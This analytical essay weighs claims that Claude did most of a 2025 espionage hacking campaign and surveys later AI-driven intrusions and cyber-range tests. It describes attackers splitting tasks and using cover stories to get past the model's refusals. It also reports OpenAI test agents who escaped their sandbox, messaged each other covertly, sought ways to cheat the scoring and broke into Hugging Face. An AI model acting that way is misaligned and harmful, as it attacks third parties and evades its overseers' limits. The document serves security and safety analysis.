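Beaumont also objected that the attackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Bob Rudis, a vice president at the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, wrote on Mastodon that the campaign mostly demonstrated trends that people had known about for years. Daniel Card, another security professional, complained that many organisations couldn't install updates or stop staff from using bad passwords, and that attackers still defeated them with simple scripts.

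These remarks are mostly about the campaign's importance, and the 90 percent figure could be correct even if Claude used only well-known tools. Easterly's version bears more directly on the figure, because she wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. If Claude's share of the wholesaler robbery had consisted mostly of starting a scanner and saving the results, a short script could have done the same work. Claude would still have done it, but we would learn little about the model from a high percentage.

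Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

The best reply is that a script can follow only the steps its author foresaw, whereas an agent can read an unexpected error, look up the software and try something else. Anthropic's two timed examples, in which Claude wrote an exploit and explored a database, include this kind of work.

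Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, accepted that the attacks themselves were "trivial" but was worried because the AI had largely orchestrated them. He thought people who dismissed the campaign for its simple techniques were missing this. Coates took the same view at the House hearing.

The strength of this reply depends on how often Claude had to adapt, which Anthropic did not report. The attackers' own code also did some of the orchestration.

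Other people had already built systems broadly similar to the spies'. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, but adds that such software still needs intensive human intervention and expertise. Hexstrike is poor evidence that AI made no difference, however, because it depends on AI agents itself.

The lack of new techniques matters less for the thresholds than it does for Beaumont's argument, because a model can remove a bottleneck using old tools. Rudis conceded that AI speeds up attacks and probably lowers labour costs, which is most of the evidence needed to show that a bottleneck has been removed, but he said this was true only for "a TINY FRACTION of adversaries". If he was right, the total effect might have been too small to matter in 2025. Anthropic later found that the method had spread to every class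 of attacker it investigated, which suggests that the fraction has grown. However, that evidence also comes from Anthropic, and is based on cases it selected as notable.

### Reliable work from an erratic model

Tentler didn't believe that attackers could get AI models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while everybody else had to deal with "asskissing, stonewalling and acid trips", by which he meant flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

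There is a direct reason to doubt the figure: an intrusion involves many steps that depend on one another, so a model that is usually right on each step can still fail at the whole. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it will complete 20 steps in a row only about 36 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it will succeed about 12 percent of the time.

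Mitrokotsa doubted the figure because, she said, linking complex phases of an attack without human validation remains difficult, and people had to correct the passwords Claude invented. She described the campaign as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic had said much the same about those decisions, so she disagreed mainly about how much work people did between them.

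Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, also thought the story was probably overstated. But he found several details convincing, including how the attackers split up tasks to get past the safeguards, the need to correct Claude's mistakes, and the small number of successful break-ins.

Tentler's comparison is based on a misreading of the percentage. Anthropic estimated how much of the work Claude did, not how often it gave the attackers what they wanted. Claude could have done most of the work and still done much of it badly. Anthropic admitted that Claude exaggerated and invented results, and most of the attempted break-ins failed. Murray, who shared Tentler's doubts about reliability, suggested that hallucination might explain the low success rate.

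The attackers also had ways to reduce the problems Tentler described. When Murray asked Claude Code to write a program he could use for hacking, it refused. The spies avoided such refusals by disguising their requests. A researcher who openly states a hostile purpose may therefore get less help than a spy who disguises it.

Errors matter less when the agent can notice them and try again. In the 20-step example, a second attempt at each failed step would raise the chance of finishing from 36 percent to about 95 percent. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the agent notices every failure, which is more realistic for stolen passwords than for claims that a document is secret. So retries could account for much of the hacking without making Claude's intelligence reports trustworthy.

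Other people also got useful hacking work out of AI in 2025. CyberScoop noted that an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboards at HackerOne, a company through which organisations pay people to report security flaws. Researchers at New York University had built a framework similar to the spies' and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

Coates told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. About 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. These were authorised tests and experiments, so they can't confirm what happened in the espionage campaign, but they make it hard to argue that the spies got something from a model that nobody else could.

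The complaints that the campaign was nothing new and that it was implausible are in some tension. If intrusions are routine enough for scripts, a capable programming agent could probably do most of the work. Murray avoided the contradiction by accepting that Claude Code could unsurprisingly perform tasks that resemble programming and doubting only whether it could do them reliably.

His position suggests the most credible way Anthropic's figure could be too high. Claude might have attempted nearly every task but needed the operators' help more often than Anthropic realised, because the company couldn't see them giving it.

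### What Anthropic stood to gain

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated for its own benefit. Card called the report "a marketing stunt", and Rudis said the hype was good for business. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When Senator Chris Murphy commented on the attack, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour.

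Anthropic did have something to gain. It ended its report by urging security teams to experiment with AI for defence, and argued that the abilities the attackers had misused made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Graham told Congress that Anthropic had already supplied its models to a large fraction of the world's biggest cybersecurity companies. He also used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

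However, the disclosure also embarrassed the company, since spies had fooled its model and gone unnoticed for up to two weeks. Magaziner told Graham that a request to look for vulnerabilities seemed like something that should be flagged immediately. Anthropic itself asked why it should keep releasing models that people could misuse on this scale. It also reported that the model had invented passwords, a detail it could have left out if it had wanted only an advertisement.

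An embarrassing disclosure can also be advertising, though. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Graham gave a flattering explanation in his written testimony, where he said the attackers had misused an American model "because our technology represents the state-of-the-art".

LeCun had interests of his own, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models. Readers can't tell from his motives or Anthropic's how much of the attack Claude carried out, but those motives are a reason to ask for the calculation behind the percentage.

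Anthropic's past claims are better evidence of whether it overstated the figures than its motives are. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of information security, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

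The blog post about the espionage campaign contained a similar error, an inflated request rate that Anthropic corrected the next day. PC Gamer also noticed that the post applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to the whole campaign rather than only to the tactical work. In each of these examples the less careful version made Claude look more capable, but there are too few of them to establish a habit of exaggeration.

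## What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures and whether human approval matters

People who found the 80 to 90 percent figure convincing mostly read it as a measure of labour saved, while sceptics wanted to see the calculation behind it. Both positions depend on what Anthropic counted as work. Counting hours, tasks, commands or decisions gives very different percentages for the same attack. Anthropic published enough detail about two jobs in the espionage campaign to calculate some of these percentages.

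### Hours, tasks and decisions

In the exploitation example, where Claude found a flaw and broke in, Anthropic put Claude's working time at one to four hours and the operator's at two to ten minutes. The human share of the total time was therefore between 0.8 percent (two minutes of human work and four hours of Claude's) and 14 percent (ten minutes and one hour). In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, so the human share was between 1.4 and 14 percent.

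The high figures for the human share combine the shortest job with the longest review, a combination that may never have occurred. If longer jobs took longer to review, the human share would be about 3 to 4 percent in the exploitation example and 4 to 5 percent in the database example. Measured by time, Claude probably did more than 90 percent of both jobs. Anthropic's estimate of the human share for the whole campaign is larger than its own examples suggest, so either the estimate includes other human work, the examples are less typical than they seem, or the estimate measures something other than time.

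Counting tasks fits the estimate better. In the exploitation example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviews the findings and approves the attack, so Claude's share is 87.5 percent. In the database example, Claude takes nine of the 11 actions, or 82 percent. Logan Graham also described the split in terms of tasks in his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, saying that the remaining 10 to 20 percent were tasks in which people reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models.

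The match may be a coincidence, and a count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides them. Anthropic groups Claude's 14 actions in the exploitation example under five headings. Counting the headings instead would reduce Claude's share to five out of seven, or 71 percent, for the same attack.

| What is counted | Human share | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, exploitation example | 0.8 to 14 percent | 86 to 99 percent |
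| Working time, database example | 1.4 to 14 percent | 86 to 99 percent |
| Listed actions, exploitation example | 2 of 16 (12.5 percent) | 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) |
| Listed actions, database example | 2 of 11 (18 percent) | 9 of 11 (82 percent) |
| Decisions to escalate the attack | 3 of 3 | None |
| Requests and approvals, supposing 5,000 requests and 6 approvals | 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent |

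Measuring Claude's share of the work by lines of code would give another figure, depending mainly on whether the count included the attack framework or only the exploits Claude wrote during the campaign.

Working time is the most useful of these for judging whether a model removes a bottleneck, because it limits how many attacks one operator can supervise. But an hour of Claude's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. If an expert would have needed ten hours to do what Claude did in one, a ten-minute human review was only 1.6 percent of the labour. If Claude instead spent most of the hour waiting for a scanner to finish, an expert could have done other work during the same wait, so Claude saved only a few minutes of skilled attention.

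### The work outside the percentage

Anthropic wrote that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which suggests Anthropic made one estimate and described it in two ways. But total effort should include much that isn't tactical, such as deciding whom to spy on and building the tools.

The largest omission is probably the time spent building the attack framework, which Anthropic didn't disclose. If two programmers worked on it for a month, they would have spent about 320 hours, or nearly 11 hours for each of 30 targets. That is far more than the operators spent on approvals in either example. With 300 targets, it would be about one hour each. The human share of the work would therefore fall as the group attacked more organisations, even if Claude did the same work on each.

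This omission is harder to defend because, in the blog post, Anthropic counts building the framework as part of the campaign's first phase and then credits AI with 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Taken literally, the percentage covers the framework, which people had to build.

Nobody outside the group knows whether the operators chose the targets in a few minutes or an intelligence service spent weeks deciding which chemical manufacturers were worth the risk.

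Checking for false results could change the percentage more. If an operator followed a ten-minute review with half an hour outside Claude testing what it had reported, the human work would total 40 minutes. The human share would rise from 14 to 40 percent on a one-hour job, and from 4 to 14 percent on a four-hour job.

Finally, Anthropic divided the work between people and Claude, although scanners, password crackers and the framework's own code did some of it. Since the two shares add up to 100 percent, Anthropic must have left out the software's work or credited it to Claude. In the robbery of the garden wholesaler, a password cracker might run for three hours after Claude spent ten seconds starting it. The result depends heavily on whether those three hours count as Claude's work.

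The estimate is therefore plausible as a rough count of the tasks done during an attack, but much less convincing as a share of everything that made the attack possible. It also doesn't establish whether Claude could have finished without the operators, because an attack may still depend on a person who does 1 percent of the work.

### Needed approval and preferred approval

Critics of the autonomy claim can say that an attack that paused three times for human permission wasn't automated from end to end. Whether they are right depends on why it paused for permission.

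Human approval may be necessary because the model would otherwise fail. The operator might notice that a password is false or that Claude has misunderstood what a server does. But spies may also want control over steps that the model could complete alone, because breaking into a foreign ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis and a careless intrusion can reveal the group's other operations.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is partly a design decision, separate from its capability. A capable agent has little autonomy if its designer makes it ask before every action. The paper describes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. An "approver", the role just before observer, steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something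 consequential.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the spies were mostly approvers. The operator who asked Claude whether it was sure was closer to a consultant, who gives the agent feedback and direction. The extortionist who "gently nudged" Claude was probably a consultant most of the time.

Feng and colleagues criticise safety frameworks, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, for relying only on whether an agent can complete certain tasks autonomously. They imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that fails unless a user gives it a simple approval. Only the first would count as dangerous under a test of full autonomy, although anyone willing to click a button could get the same result from either.

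This is a strong argument against treating every approval as a defence, but it applies only when the approval is simple. If the approver has to be an experienced hacker who can spot Claude's mistakes, a novice couldn't do the job. The supply of experienced hackers would then still limit the number of attacks, though each of them could supervise more than before.

Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a person, which sounds like a claim that the approvals were necessary. But his only support was that the models requested approval, and a model can request approval it doesn't need. Professional testers usually get permission before they exploit a flaw, so Claude may have asked because of the attackers' cover story. It may also have asked because of instructions in the framework.

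The published details suggest that the reasons for the three approvals differed. Claude had confirmed that its exploit would work before the break-in, and the framework could have tested the stolen passwords by itself. The operators therefore seem more likely to have kept these two approvals by preference than by necessity, although an expert may also have stopped Claude from wasting time or setting off alarms.

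The group probably did need a person to judge which data was valuable in the final selection. Claude had already downloaded the material by then, so the group may have needed the review to get good intelligence but not to carry out the theft.

### How to tell them apart

Anthropic could help clarify whether human approval mattered, without running new tests, by counting how often the operators rejected a proposal or changed Claude's plan. A rate of two in a hundred would suggest that they were mostly giving permission, while forty in a hundred would suggest that they were correcting Claude. The company has at least some of the operators' messages, since Klein has described several to reporters.

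Knowing how long the operator took to answer each request would also help. An operator who approves hours of work within ten seconds can't have checked much of it. Feng and colleagues warn of such "rubber stamping", in which users stop paying attention and approve things they didn't mean to. But a quick answer doesn't prove that the approval was unnecessary, because an expert may spot a bad plan at a glance.

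It would also help to know whether the attackers ever removed an approval point. If they let Claude use some stolen passwords without asking, and those intrusions went about as well as the others, they probably preferred to approve steps but didn't need to. Anthropic's descriptions of how closely people supervised the passwords are inconsistent, so Claude may have used some without approval.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no human help. If it doesn't reach a required success rate, a user joins in, but only to approve or reject. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach the required rate.

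Researchers could test how much the human approvals mattered in the espionage campaign by building a similar framework and running it on practice networks, first with expert approvers and then with a program that always answers yes. If the system broke into 12 of 100 networks with the experts and 11 with the program, the experts were adding little. They were essential if the number fell from 12 to 1 without them.

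The required success rate would have to match what the attacker needs. Developers who want a reliable product might ask for 90 percent, but the spies apparently thought it worthwhile to attack about 30 organisations and get into a handful. An agent that succeeded without human help one time in ten might therefore be very useful to them, even if a company would find it useless.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so human approvals shouldn't count against a model meeting it if the attackers merely preferred to have them. Approvals should count if the model can't succeed without them, but how much depends on the threshold. OpenAI's High level seems to allow a person to briefly approve each stage, while its Critical level doesn't. On the evidence Anthropic has published, the approval points alone don't rule out calling the espionage campaign end-to-end in the looser sense.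 A more serious objection is that we don't know how much checking people did, which could have taken far longer than the approvals and required much more skill.

### Anthropic's 0 to 100 risk score

Anthropic has since tried to rank attackers without dividing the work between human and AI. In their June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score combines the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution to the harm the attacker asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

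The researchers add these components because Anthropic wanted to notice dangerous uses of its models even when a component was missing or unknown. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the threat, the victim's vulnerability and the impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks one of them fails.

Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce an exploit that could spread from machine to machine. Suppose the user scores 0 for malicious intent, but the model's contribution scores 0.9 and the potential impact 0.8. Multiplying the scores gives 0, as though nothing had happened. Adding them with equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, gives 57 out of 100. Adding also gives a substantial score to a criminal who has built working malware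 but hasn't yet used it.

The drawback is that the scores don't predict success. They measure how concerned Anthropic thinks defenders should be.

The espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account. But dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27) and accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

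The number of techniques attackers used also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. About 80 percent of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, so using an agent didn't distinguish an attacker from most of the others either.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the espionage group stood out because of its scaffolding, which let Claude link many stages of an attack and make decisions along the way. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for this. It lists techniques such as stealing passwords, so a group that steals them by hand gets the same entry as one whose agent decides when to steal them. The low correlation supports a modest version of this conclusion, that counting techniques is a bad way to find the most dangerous attackers.

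It doesn't show that the campaign got its score because of its autonomy. A state-sponsored group that broke into government networks would probably score highly for threat and impact even if its members had typed most of the commands themselves. To isolate the effect of autonomy, the researchers would have to compare attackers with similar skills and victims but different scaffolding, and they had only one case like this.

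Some of the other patterns may partly reflect how the score is calculated. Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and the study calls this activity the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. But the activity also has one of the highest weights in the score. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers removed technical skill from the score before testing how well it predicted the rest. They report no similar check for techniques such as moving through a network.

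Anthropic also scored its own cases. It designed the score, chose the accounts, summarised what each had done and decided what the summaries meant. Klein, whose team investigated the espionage campaign, is one of the study's three authors. Verizon published some of the results in its annual data breach report, but Anthropic supplied the data, so this wasn't an independent check. A score of 100 is good evidence that Anthropic considers the campaign the most worrying in its files, but it doesn't measure how many times an operator had to correct Claude.

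### The human role in the campaigns of 2026

The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 better show which jobs people have given up. Anthropic says AI carried out or coordinated most of the attacks, while people still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and decided how to make money from it. Attackers seem to have kept the decisions at the start and end of an attack and handed over more of the work in between.

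The level of automation can vary within a single operation. The Russian espionage group's agents rebuilt its malware automatically, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement. Yet Anthropic cites the same group as an example of a person making each targeting decision. A single percentage for the whole operation would hide this difference.

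Rewriting malware is easy to automate because the agents can check whether a security product detects the new version. There is no such test for choosing which official's email to steal, and the group had good reasons to want to control that choice.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates divided the work between people and AI differently. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws and kept working while their owners were away, and one automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule. People mostly developed the system, used its results and took part in break-ins. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, credits the two students with running the search for flaws, but Anthropic describes them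 as members of a larger group.

A Russian-speaking criminal is the most direct comparison with the spies of 2025. One of the criminal's systems looked for weaknesses in live websites and exploited them in a single automated process, without human supervision. The spies had required a person's approval between those two steps. The criminal's system used a publicly available attack program, so this approval evidently isn't necessary for every attack of this kind. It may still have been necessary for the spies, who used older models against targets that may have been harder to break into.

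The same criminal ran another system in which a person defined the scope of each attack before the agents began. Later, attacks from the same infrastructure hit about thirty AI companies in about four days. They repeated a method that had worked once, with slight changes for each company. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. Faster and less supervised attacks therefore didn't necessarily achieve what the attacker wanted.

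The attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates offer evidence on whether the person approving an AI's actions has to be an expert. Anthropic wrote that an operator often "may not directly understand each target environment" and leaves the details to the AI. Someone who doesn't understand a network can approve an attack on it but can't reliably correct the agent's mistakes. One of these attacks went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If Anthropic is right about how little the operators understood, expert checking was less necessary in these cases than it seems to have been in 2025.

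Anthropic also warned that greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the criminal and espionage campaigns, people wanted the attacks to happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

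OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents had to exploit flaws in practice software and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. They were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI says their actions outside the test were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve it.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the assigned tasks were impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for downloading software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages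 and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised much of this themselves. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent.

Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face passwords and tokens that people had accidentally left on the internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its server processes, take full control of at least one machine and download four private collections of code. They went from searching for a way in to stealing data without stopping at any of the three points where the espionage campaign required human approval. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report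 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among its main findings that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack.

The evidence is better than for either campaign of 2025. The victim is known and itself disclosed the intrusion. With the help of AI, the outside investigators read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic's critics had asked for. But OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover, and it could remove confidential information from their report. METR acknowledges that the AI systems it used for much of the analysis were often unreliable. The extent of the damage was outside METR's remit, so the details of what the agents took come from OpenAI.

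OpenAI's staff made the break-in possible by building the test environment, telling the agents to hack something and paying to run tens of thousands of them. If building the framework counted as part of the attack, as some critics of Anthropic's figure want, people would have done a substantial share of this one too. But none of the staff chose Hugging Face, approved an exploit or checked a stolen password. This is a reason to separate building a system from supervising it, even though the spies, unlike OpenAI's staff, built theirs in order to attack.

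The agents also did some of the checking that the spies had done for Claude. When one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files, agents in separate tests reproduced it. Others tested stolen credentials and reported which ones worked. With hundreds of agents trying things at once, the group could make progress even if many attempts failed, as long as a successful one was posted to the message board.

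The break-in shows that a real intrusion can happen without human approval, but it doesn't prove that the Claude of 2025 could have managed without its operators. It took place ten months after Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, and an unreleased research model carried out most of it. OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). An ordinary criminal also couldn't have run so many agents so cheaply.

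It also shows what can go wrong when no person checks the agents' conclusions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't rely on it because they had concluded from a research paper that the scoring system would check their records and disqualify them for cheating. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

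## Whether the targets were well defended and how much harm was done

An attack that runs without human approval is less impressive if the victim had neglected its defences. OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets", and Meta's Cyber 1 requires a victim that follows best practice. Anthropic did not describe the victims' defences in either campaign, so the evidence is indirect and consists mainly of how the attackers chose their targets, how they got in, and what they could do once inside.

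### The extortionist's victims

The extortionist scanned thousands of VPN endpoints and went after the ones that looked vulnerable. This would have screened out the better-defended organisations in any industry, including hospitals and defence contractors, so the 17 organisations targeted were probably less well defended than was typical in their industries.

The simulated instructions file that Anthropic published also suggests that the victims were poorly defended. It required Claude to try a few common passwords on many accounts ("password spraying") once it had a list of a victim's users. This works mostly where some employees choose bad passwords and can log in with only a password. The file also included instructions to exploit the current year's known flaws, and a simulated session summary mentions "legacy" ones. Meta's two examples of best practice, full updates and multi-factor authentication,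 would have stopped much of this.

There are a few signs that the targets had some defenses. Claude's first attempts to hide a program from Windows's built-in antivirus failed, so at least one victim (or the operator's own test machine) had the antivirus running. But leaving on an antivirus that comes with Windows is a very low standard of defense. The operator also abandoned several targets, which may have been better defended.

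### What a famous victim proves

The spies seem to have picked organisations for their intelligence value, so their choice wasn't biased towards weak targets in the same way. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented case of an AI agent getting into "confirmed high-value targets". However, an organisation can hold valuable information and still be poorly defended.

A larger organization can even be easier to break into. Suppose the garden wholesaler has five machines that outsiders can reach, each with a 5 percent chance of being badly neglected. The chance that at least one is neglected is 23 percent. A multinational with much better staff might reduce the chance to 0.1 percent per machine but have 2,000 machines, which raises the chance of at least one being neglected to about 86 percent. An attacker who examines all 2,000 needs to find only one, and Claude let the spies examine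 many machines with little effort.

A well-run company expects attackers to break into a machine occasionally and limits what they can do next. Claude's actions after the first break-in are therefore better evidence of how well the victims were defended than the victims' names are, and they don't suggest very strong defences. Claude stole credentials and tried them on one system after another, which is easiest when credentials are stored in readable files and each one opens several systems.

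Security teams also look for this pattern of repeated logins. Anthropic did not mention any victim noticing it, but might not have known if one did. If none did, it would be hard to call those networks hardened.

Basic weaknesses still let AI models into real systems a year later. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials.

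### A handful of successes in thirty attempts

The spies got into as many as four of about 30 targets, or 13 percent. Two very different situations could have produced that result.

In the first scenario, 26 of the targets had good defences, the other four each had a neglected server, and Claude got into only those four. The campaign would then be some evidence that Claude couldn't break into a well-defended target.

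In the second case, all 30 targets had reasonable defences and Claude had about a one-in-eight chance of breaking into each. It would then have broken into four reasonably hardened targets, which is close to what OpenAI's High threshold describes.

Anthropic could help distinguish these by publishing why each failed attack stopped. Some may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the victim's defences, for example because Claude made a mistake or Anthropic banned the account. For now, it is reasonable to guess that the spies' victims were better defended than the extortionist's, but that guess is based only on what kinds of organisations they were.

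Later attacks give little reason to assume that the victims were well defended. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by AI agents, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Good networks can contain old weaknesses, but organisations that fix them promptly are less likely to be victims.

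### Simulated networks with known defences

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the network themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a 32-step simulated intrusion called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, and the steps include reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agent may process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

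The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. As of July 2026, AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI has since built a much harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route for an attacker (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network separates its corporate, management and research systems, gives administrators a dedicated workstation, and runs software on its machines that looks for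 malicious activity. The models received a single objective, to take control of the research systems, and no hints.

| Model | Network | Complete attacks | Other results | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
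| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 | December 2026 |

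The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its Critical level. The models also invented techniques and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Even Zero Energy lacked some defenses that a careful company would have. No person or AI system responded to alarms, whereas a real security team might have had 15 hours to notice the typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. On the other hand, the network had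 no real employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers find in real companies.

The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful result for judging the 2025 campaigns. OpenAI released the model in 2026 and it never got through Zero Energy, so it is very unlikely that the Claude of mid-2025 could have done so alone. If Claude needed little help in the espionage campaign, the networks it entered were probably easier than Zero Energy, and it is hard to argue that they were very well defended. If they were just as hard, the operators and their attack framework must have contributed a great deal.

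### What the tests of 2025 showed

Anthropic did not say which Claude model either attacker used. The newest available at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.1, released in August. Sonnet 4.5 came out after Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign.

Anthropic reported its tests of the two May models in their system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges that involved breaking into several connected machines, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Neither solved any of the hard challenges in web hacking or in exploiting flaws in software on a remote server.

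One test was much closer to the espionage campaign. Anthropic gave Opus 4 attack scaffolding developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and ran it on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. The company considered this its most realistic test of autonomous attacks, but it published no scores. It wrote only that Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" than an older model, and it did not run the test on Sonnet 4. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the results of the most relevant test showed signs of the risk.

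Irregular helped Anthropic with the testing, and its *From Scripts to Strategy* describes how the models failed. In one test, Sonnet 4 tried to save a program in a folder that didn't exist. It correctly diagnosed the error and created the folder, but then moved on to something else without saving the program. In another test, it searched a network for a server but skipped more than half of the possible addresses. Irregular concluded that the models still had trouble sticking to a long plan "without extensive scaffolding".

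*Ransomware 3.0*, an August 2025 paper from New York University, describes scaffolding that let modest language models, which anyone can download, take a ransomware attack from reconnaissance to a tailored ransom note. But the program left out some of the hardest parts of an attack, including lateral movement, keeping a foothold, and advanced methods of avoiding detection, so it is little evidence that a model could get through a defended network.

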